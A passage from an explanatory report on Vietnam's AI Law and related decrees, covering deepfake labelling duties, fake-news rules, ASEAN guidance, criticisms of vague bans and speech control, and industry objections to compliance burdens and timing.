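| Add a hidden mark | Company behind the generator | No separate duty | Company behind the generator |
| Add a visible label | Agency | Company behind the generator | Company behind the generator; the platform adds a notice |
| Declare the video as AI-made when posting | No separate duty | No duty under the Act | Agency |
| Check the video | State agencies, if it may be fake news | Nobody under the Act | Platform, using the file's metadata |

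The agency is a deployer in Vietnam because it uses the generator in commercial work. In South Korea, it probably has no duty under the AI Basic Act, since it only uses someone else's tool and doesn't offer an AI product or service. According to the International Trade Administration, Korean guidance calls for clearer labels on content that users can download or share than on content that stays inside an app. The generator's operator would therefore have to make sure the downloaded clip is identifiable as AI-made.

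Vietnam's AI Law doesn't require the social network to look for marks or labels. A separate measure, Decree 328 of 19 August 2026, governs fake news. Dân trí's *Tin giả, tin sai sự thật sẽ bị gắn nhãn* (2026) reported that it would take effect on 5 October. Under the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 328/2026/ND-CP prevention and combat of fake news and false information* (2026), ministries and local authorities investigate suspicious content. If they conclude it is fake, they must label it "FAKE NEWS, FALSE INFORMATION" within 24 hours. Platforms, including foreign ones that serve people in Vietnam, must then block or remove it.

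This label warns viewers that the content is false, not merely that AI made it. Under the decree, fake news must be at least partly untrue and harm national security, public order or someone's lawful rights or interests. The authorised phone advert would probably not qualify. A news outlet that ran the clip would have its own duty to verify and label it, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *AI-generated press content must be labelled under new rules*.

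Suppose a fan makes the clip for fun, without the singer's permission. Vietnam's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-commercial use, so the fan has no duty to label the clip under Article 11. In China the fan must still declare it. The fan could nevertheless be fined in Vietnam for the content itself. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam sets fines up to 50 million VND for fake news* reports fines of 20 to 30 million dong (roughly 800 to 1,200 dollars) for social media users who share fabricated content that harms someone's reputation.

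The legal risk is much greater if the person in the video is a senior politician. Decree 328 puts false content that damages the reputation of top Party or state leaders in its most serious category, which officials must check first. A correct AI label might not help, since the definition depends on whether the content is untrue and harmful. Even before the AI Law took effect, a Vietnamese court sentenced Le Trung Khoa, a journalist based in Berlin, in absentia to 17 years in prison for content against the government. Le reported that the indictment cited deepfakes of Party and government leaders.

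Experts disagree on whether the generator's maker would also be liable in Vietnam. Nguyen Duc Lam, an adviser at the Institute of Policy Studies in Hanoi, told Le that the user, not OpenAI, is responsible for illegal content made with ChatGPT, as long as the content carries the right AI label. Jeff Nijsse, a lecturer at RMIT University in Hanoi, said that systems "capable of" making political deepfakes or explicit images without consent break the law's bans.

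Lam's view is closer to the text. Article 7 bans developing or providing AI *for the purpose of* harmful deception, and a general video generator has many other purposes. Still, a company that knew its tool was used mainly to make such deepfakes would struggle to rely on that distinction.

### ASEAN's voluntary guides

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the bloc's digital ministers endorsed in 2024, sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability. It advises companies to decide how closely people should supervise an AI system based on how likely and how severe any harm would be. A 2025 supplement on generative AI adds recommendations on testing, incident reporting and tracing where content came from. No authority can fine a company for ignoring either document.

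Both draw heavily on Singapore's work. Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and later added versions for generative AI and for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It also offers AI Verify, a toolkit companies can use to test their own systems. These are all voluntary, but Singapore has binding rules for some harms, such as a 2024 law that bans deepfakes of candidates during elections.

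Under the ASEAN guide, a bank that uses AI to approve loans would consider the risks and decide for itself whether a loan officer should review each decision. In Vietnam, that choice can determine whether the system counts as high-risk.

In March 2026, Le described Vietnam as the first country in Southeast Asia with a comprehensive AI law in effect. Several neighbours were working on rules of their own around the start of the year:

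- **Malaysia:** The government was drafting an AI governance bill and hoped to bring it to parliament around the middle of 2026.
- **Thailand:** A government agency had consulted the public in 2025 on draft principles for an AI law.
- **Indonesia:** The government was preparing presidential regulations on an AI roadmap and AI ethics, which would not need a vote in parliament.
- **Philippines:** Members of Congress had introduced several competing bills.

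Any of these may have moved on since then.

### Will neighbours follow Vietnam?

Vy Ngo Nguyen Thao argues in the MediaLaws article that Vietnam's law could appeal to governments that want political stability and control over their own technology. The law contains principles that governments elsewhere recognise, such as transparency, accountability and risk levels, but doesn't need the EU's expensive compliance system. It also gives the executive wide discretion. The article warns that the emphasis on security could gradually shift AI governance from protecting people towards a "more state-centric model".

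The argument is plausible, but so far it is a prediction about motives. The article doesn't show that any neighbour has borrowed from Vietnam's law, and it says Vietnam may simply add one more model to an already varied region. Even if neighbours passed similar laws, that wouldn't prove that they copied Vietnam, because Thailand was drafting AI rules as early as 2022 and any country can take risk levels directly from the EU. Better evidence would be a neighbour adopting a more distinctive part of Vietnam's law, such as a high-risk list that the prime minister controls or a rule that the deployer pays first.

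Vietnam wants regional influence, but its most recent proposal would not have its neighbours adopt its law. Viet Nam News' *Deputy PM calls on ASEAN to develop AI use principles* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Lê Tiến Châu, speaking at the ASEAN Law Forum in Hanoi on 18 August, called for common principles on AI in lawmaking and law enforcement, not on AI in general. Châu wanted ASEAN to base them on the existing voluntary guide, by consensus and with respect for each member's sovereignty. Châu also proposed sharing standards for legal data, training legal staff and maintaining contacts between experts.

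The opposite worry is that each country will write different rules. A company selling the same loan-approval system in five ASEAN countries could then face five definitions of high risk and five sets of paperwork. Large companies could afford this more easily than small ones, which might stay out of the smaller markets.

Article 32 of the AI Law offers a partial remedy by encouraging countries to recognise each other's conformity assessments. Mutual recognition would spare companies repeated checks, but it depends on agreements with other governments, and neighbours without binding rules have no equivalent assessments to recognise. Rohit Kumar, who runs a company that helps others build compliant AI systems, told Le that most countries will probably have some AI regulation within ten years and that companies should get used to the differences.

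## Is the law too vague or too burdensome?

Critics of the AI Law say it gives officials too much discretion or requires too much of companies too soon. Decree 142 and Decision 33 addressed many of the complaints about high-risk systems. But the bans in Article 7 remain broad, and companies that launch a new chatbot or image generator probably still get no extra time to comply.

### How much does the law leave to the government?

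Seventeen of the law's 35 articles leave details to the government, according to the MediaLaws article, which calls this "a deliberate strategy of administrative elasticity".

The count is about right. In VGP's translation, 18 articles require the government to make further rules. The total is 17 without Article 12, on incidents, where the Vietnamese original, the National Assembly's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), tells the government to "regulate" reporting rather than "regulate in detail", the wording in the other articles. Three more articles leave the national AI strategy, a training programme and an ethics framework to the Prime Minister or the science minister. Including Article 12, that makes 21 articles that leave rules or documents to the executive.

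The number is a poor measure of how vague the law is for companies, because eight of the 18 articles concern infrastructure, funding and other support. Articles 9 to 14 matter most. They cover risk levels, notices, labels, incidents, conformity assessment and high-risk duties. Decree 142 now has rules on all of these, and Decision 33 supplies the high-risk list. The biggest remaining gap is the size of the fines. Baker McKenzie points out that the AI Law sets no maximum fines, unlike Vietnam's Personal Data Protection Law.

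Nguyen Duc Lam, the Institute of Policy Studies adviser, told Le that the breadth is deliberate. Lam expected the Prime Minister to update the high-risk criteria every year to keep pace with AI, but added that "whether we can actually catch up is another matter".

This is a good defence of the high-risk list, because the Prime Minister can change the list without going back to the National Assembly, though Decision 33 sets no date for the next update. It is a weaker defence of the bans, because the law never tells the government to fill in their details.

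### Bans that no decree has to define

Baker McKenzie's lawyers criticise the wording of two articles in particular. They describe the bans in Article 7 as intentionally broad and say this gives local authorities "extensive enforcement powers". Article 15 makes deployers of medium-risk systems answer to officials for how they protect people's legitimate rights but sets no threshold for failure, and the lawyers warn that it could be enforced inconsistently. Neither article is among the 18 that the law requires the government to clarify, though the government may still do so.

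Article 7, for instance, begins by banning the misuse of AI to "infringe upon the legitimate rights and interests" of others. An official could try to apply this ban to an AI-written product comparison that reduces a competitor's sales, even if everything in it is true.

The MediaLaws article objects to two undefined terms, "violating lawful rights and interests" and "severely harmful AI deployment". The first is close to the wording of Article 7. The second doesn't appear in VGP's translation. The nearest phrase there is "serious harm", which the law doesn't define either.

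### Speech and state control

Two clauses of Article 7 matter most for speech. One bans using AI to make or spread fake material that could do serious damage to national security or public order. The material doesn't have to have harmed anyone, and the clause doesn't mention an intent to deceive. The same article's ban on manipulation requires both intent and serious harm.

The other clause bans using AI for any act that another law prohibits, so using AI to make a post that breaks the Cybersecurity Law also breaks the AI Law. Le reports that the Cybersecurity Law outlaws a wide range of "toxic content", from scams to immoral and anti-state material. Its revised version, due to take effect in July 2026, also prohibits using AI to create and post unlawful deepfakes.

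Vietnam could already punish such content without the AI Law, as the 17-year sentence for the journalist Le Trung Khoa shows. The law mainly adds pressure on companies. According to Le, a company that fails to label such deepfakes properly would also be liable. Under Article 28, inspectors looking into a violation can demand training data and system logs, and a chatbot's logs may well show what its users asked. Article 31 limits requests to what is necessary and proportionate, but officials are the first to judge what meets that standard.

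The law exempts AI that serves only national defence, security or cipher purposes, so it puts fewer limits on the state's security work. The MediaLaws article also notes that the Ministry of Public Security oversees the creation of essential datasets for AI. The article warns that technical regulation could become hard to distinguish from political control in areas such as predictive policing and biometric systems.

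Neither Le nor the MediaLaws article cites a human rights group's assessment, though such groups may have published their own. The concern about speech is therefore based on the law's wording and Vietnam's enforcement of other laws, not on known cases under Article 7.

### Six gaps, checked against the later rules

Some of the criticism comes from inside the state. Nong Duc Tai works at the People's Security Academy, which trains security officers. Nong's article, *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence*, praises the law overall but lists six gaps. It treats the high-risk list as still to come and cites Article 28 for ethics duties that are in Article 27, so it may partly reflect an earlier text of the law.

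Nong objected that the law didn't say which systems belong at each risk level. Decision 33 now lists the high-risk systems. But Nong also wanted objective criteria, and the decision mostly repeats the law's general test of significant damage. It doesn't explain why aircraft refuelling is on the list and hiring is not.

**Liability.** Nong worries that victims can't prove fault when nobody can explain how a system reached its decision. Victims of high-risk systems don't have to prove fault, since the deployer must compensate them even if it followed the rules. Victims of other systems, including hiring tools, must rely on general civil law. Nong suggests compulsory insurance or compensation funds, but Article 14 only encourages providers and deployers to take out insurance.

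The gap in **private-sector ethics** remains. State bodies must follow the national ethics framework and assess the impact of systems that significantly affect people's rights, but the law only encourages companies to follow the framework. A state employment office that ranks job-seekers with AI would probably need an impact assessment, while a private recruiter using the same software would not.

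The law gives people no right to get an explanation of an AI decision, object to it or have a human review it. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must tell affected people how the system works, but only in general terms. A rejected loan applicant might learn that a bank's system considers income and debts, but not why it turned them down.

Decree 142 includes rights for people affected by AI in state administration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Minister signed decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence including user rights*. These rights wouldn't help the bank's customer, who can't use the AI Law to demand that a loan officer review the application.

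**Training data and copyright.** Article 7 bans training AI in ways that breach intellectual property law but does not say what counts as a breach. A separate decree, No. 134, covers that and took effect on 9 April 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam redefining copyright for AI* (2026) reports that the decree sets conditions for copyright in works made with AI's help and regulates text-and-data mining (the automated analysis of large numbers of works) for AI. Nong's criticism therefore applies to the AI Law but not to Vietnamese law as a whole.

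Nong doubts that regulators have enough money, expertise and coordination to enforce the law, a problem that better wording can't solve. Article 10 calls for periodic inspections of high-risk systems and allows sample checks of medium-risk ones. Both will take trained staff. After Decree 142 came out, VCI Legal wrote that it was still unclear which organisations could carry out conformity assessments. Decision 33 made this less urgent by requiring outside certification for only six kinds of system.

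### Early objections from companies

Vietnamese firms questioned how burdensome the law would be while it was still a draft. In comments for a Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry workshop in October 2025, FPT (2025), one of the country's largest technology companies, warned against applying rules like the EU AI Act straight away, arguing that even highly developed countries find this hard. But FPT also saw an advantage in starting early, because Vietnam could build its AI industry to high standards from the start.

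The law firm Lexcomm (2025) said that assessing every high-risk system before launch would heavily burden providers with thousands of models worldwide. It suggested limiting the duty to systems that were on the Prime Minister's list or likely to be added. The final rules are close to this suggestion if Tilleke & Gibbins are right that the high-risk duties apply only to listed systems.

BSA, the software industry group, filed its comments on 20 October. According to BSA's *Vietnam* (2025), the group wanted the law to focus on high-risk systems, separate the roles of developers and deployers, and drop requirements to keep data in the country. It also asked for more consultation and a reasonable amount of time between when the detailed rules are published and when they take effect.

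The enacted law separates the roles but still requires dossiers and notices for medium-risk systems. It imposes no general duty to store data in Vietnam, though important applications in essential sectors must run on national AI infrastructure. BSA got little of what it wanted on timing, since Decree 142 took effect the day after the government issued it.

### The call for an 18-month delay

On 27 February, two days before the law took effect, CCIA (2026), a US trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called for an 18-month moratorium. It argued that Vietnam needed time to build its capacity for conformity assessments. It cited as precedents "enforcement moratoria" of 18 months in the EU and 12 months in South Korea.

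The Korean figure is about right, since the grace period there is at least a year, but the EU figure is not. In February 2026 the EU had only proposed a delay, of up to 16 months for the rules on Annex III systems and up to a year for those on AI in regulated products. The proposal would not have paused enforcement generally, because the EU's bans already applied and would have stayed in force.

Vietnam didn't grant the moratorium, but Decision 33 later gave some companies nearly the same relief. A listed system in healthcare, education or finance that began operating between March and mid-August 2026 has until 1 September 2027 to comply, 18 months after the law took effect.

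### What US business groups asked for in May

On 20 May 2026, five US business groups, including BSA and the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote to Prime Minister Lê Minh Hưng about Decree 142. Their letter, BSA's *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation* (2026), warned of "avoidable friction" for American suppliers while the two countries were working towards a trade agreement. The first five rows of the table list the letter's five requests, and the last two rows come from its annex.

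| Request | What the rules provide | What the groups didn't get |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 months for new systems | Until 1 March 2027 for listed systems that start within six months of 15 August 2026 | The full period, or extra time for other new systems |
| Consultation on the high-risk list | A draft was open to comment in February 2026 | A promise in Decision 33 to consult on updates |
| General-purpose AI not high- or medium-risk by default | Risk levels apply to systems, not to models alone | An exemption for general chatbots, which are probably medium-risk |
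| Use of international standards for high-risk duties | Equivalent international documentation accepted for classification | Clear acceptance of a standard as proof of compliance |
| Flexible labels | Free choice of hidden marking | Permission to use hidden marks instead of visible labels |
| No numerical triggers | One passenger threshold, two thresholds set by the State Bank | Removal of all three |
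| No high-risk status for tools that only support human decisions | Most entries apply only without human review | A general exemption |

Several of these provisions were already in Decree 142 when the groups wrote their letter, so they weren't concessions to it. One of them, described in index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*, requires a model to be classified only when it is part of a specific system. Decision 33 came six weeks after the letter, but earlier comments, including BSA's in February, may have influenced it just as much.

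Decree 142 also reduced the burden in ways not shown in the table. For example, it allows data-protection assessments to be reused and exempts internal tools and office software. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the exemptions can also cover technical editing and some back-end processing, and providers generally don't have to hand over raw training data.

### Where the complaints still stand

The strongest remaining complaint is about timing. The letter was right in May that new systems had no grace period. Decision 33 later added one. In LuatVietnam's translation, the clause that adds it doesn't explicitly limit it to listed systems, but the decision as a whole deals only with the list, so the grace period probably doesn't cover a new chatbot.

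Oddly, this means that a company that launched an AI system for approving large loans in October 2026 has until March 2027 to comply, while one that launched a customer-service chatbot on the same day probably had to notify the ministry before launching. Listed systems also get less extra time the later they start, and one that starts in mid-February 2027 will get about two weeks.

The groups also asked the government to restore an exemption from fines for first-time violations. The exemption matters less for now because no decree is known to have set fines under the AI Law.

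The groups got most of what they wanted on numerical thresholds. They had complained that several ministries put fixed limits, such as numbers of users, into the draft list. The final list has one such figure, for AI that allocates take-off and landing slots at international airports with more than five million passengers a year. Two banking entries depend on amounts that the State Bank sets.

However, removing the numbers made two entries vaguer. They now apply to systems used on a "large scale" but give no figure. A company can check whether it has passed a numerical limit, even if the groups called such limits arbitrary.

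Most tools that only advise people are also not on the high-risk list. One exception is software that scores applications for ethnic-policy benefits, which is high-risk even if officials make the final decision.

The dispute over labels is partly about who is responsible for them. The groups wanted the duty to fall on whoever publishes the content, rather than on providers or deployers. Article 11 already makes the deployer responsible for the visible label, and in commercial work the deployer is often the publisher. The groups also argued that people can easily remove visible labels and may stop noticing them. Hidden marks solve the removal problem, but viewers can't see them without software.

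Officials present the law as a compromise. Lao Động's *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation* describes self-assessment followed by inspection as a balance between control and innovation. The MediaLaws article warns that companies that classify their own systems may choose too low a risk level to avoid stricter duties.

### What it means for a start-up

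Vietnamese technology companies told Le that the high-risk criteria could delay products and create paperwork that small firms can't easily handle. Lam replied that start-ups should look beyond the risk levels, because the law also offers them substantial support. Under Article 25, small firms are to receive free template dossiers, self-assessment tools and training, and help with assessment costs. But the government sets the conditions, so the value of the support depends on later rules and on funding.

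Suppose a start-up in Da Nang launches a tutoring chatbot in November 2026 that follows the school curriculum and takes its material from the open internet. The chatbot is probably medium-risk at first, so the start-up must prepare a dossier and notify the ministry before launch. The dossier covers the chatbot's purpose, users, main input data and risk controls.

If the chatbot becomes popular, it may fall under the list's entry for self-study tools that use uncontrolled sources on a large scale. The start-up would then have until 1 March 2027 to complete a conformity assessment, which it could do itself. The longer deadline for education covers only systems that were running before 15 August. Since the entry gives no number of learners, the start-up can't easily tell when it applies. It can ask the ministry for guidance, or stay outside the entry by using only checked teaching materials.

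### Is there evidence of actual costs?

There is little evidence so far. The May letter says that companies may have to delay products, and CCIA says that uncertainty could deter firms from entering the market. The letter, CCIA and the start-ups in Le's article give no cost figures and name no product that a company delayed or withdrew. Companies may have cost figures that they haven't published.

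It is also early to measure costs. The portal for notices opened only in late August, and most older systems don't have to comply until 2027. Companies launching medium-risk systems will probably have the first useful figures, because their duties have already begun.
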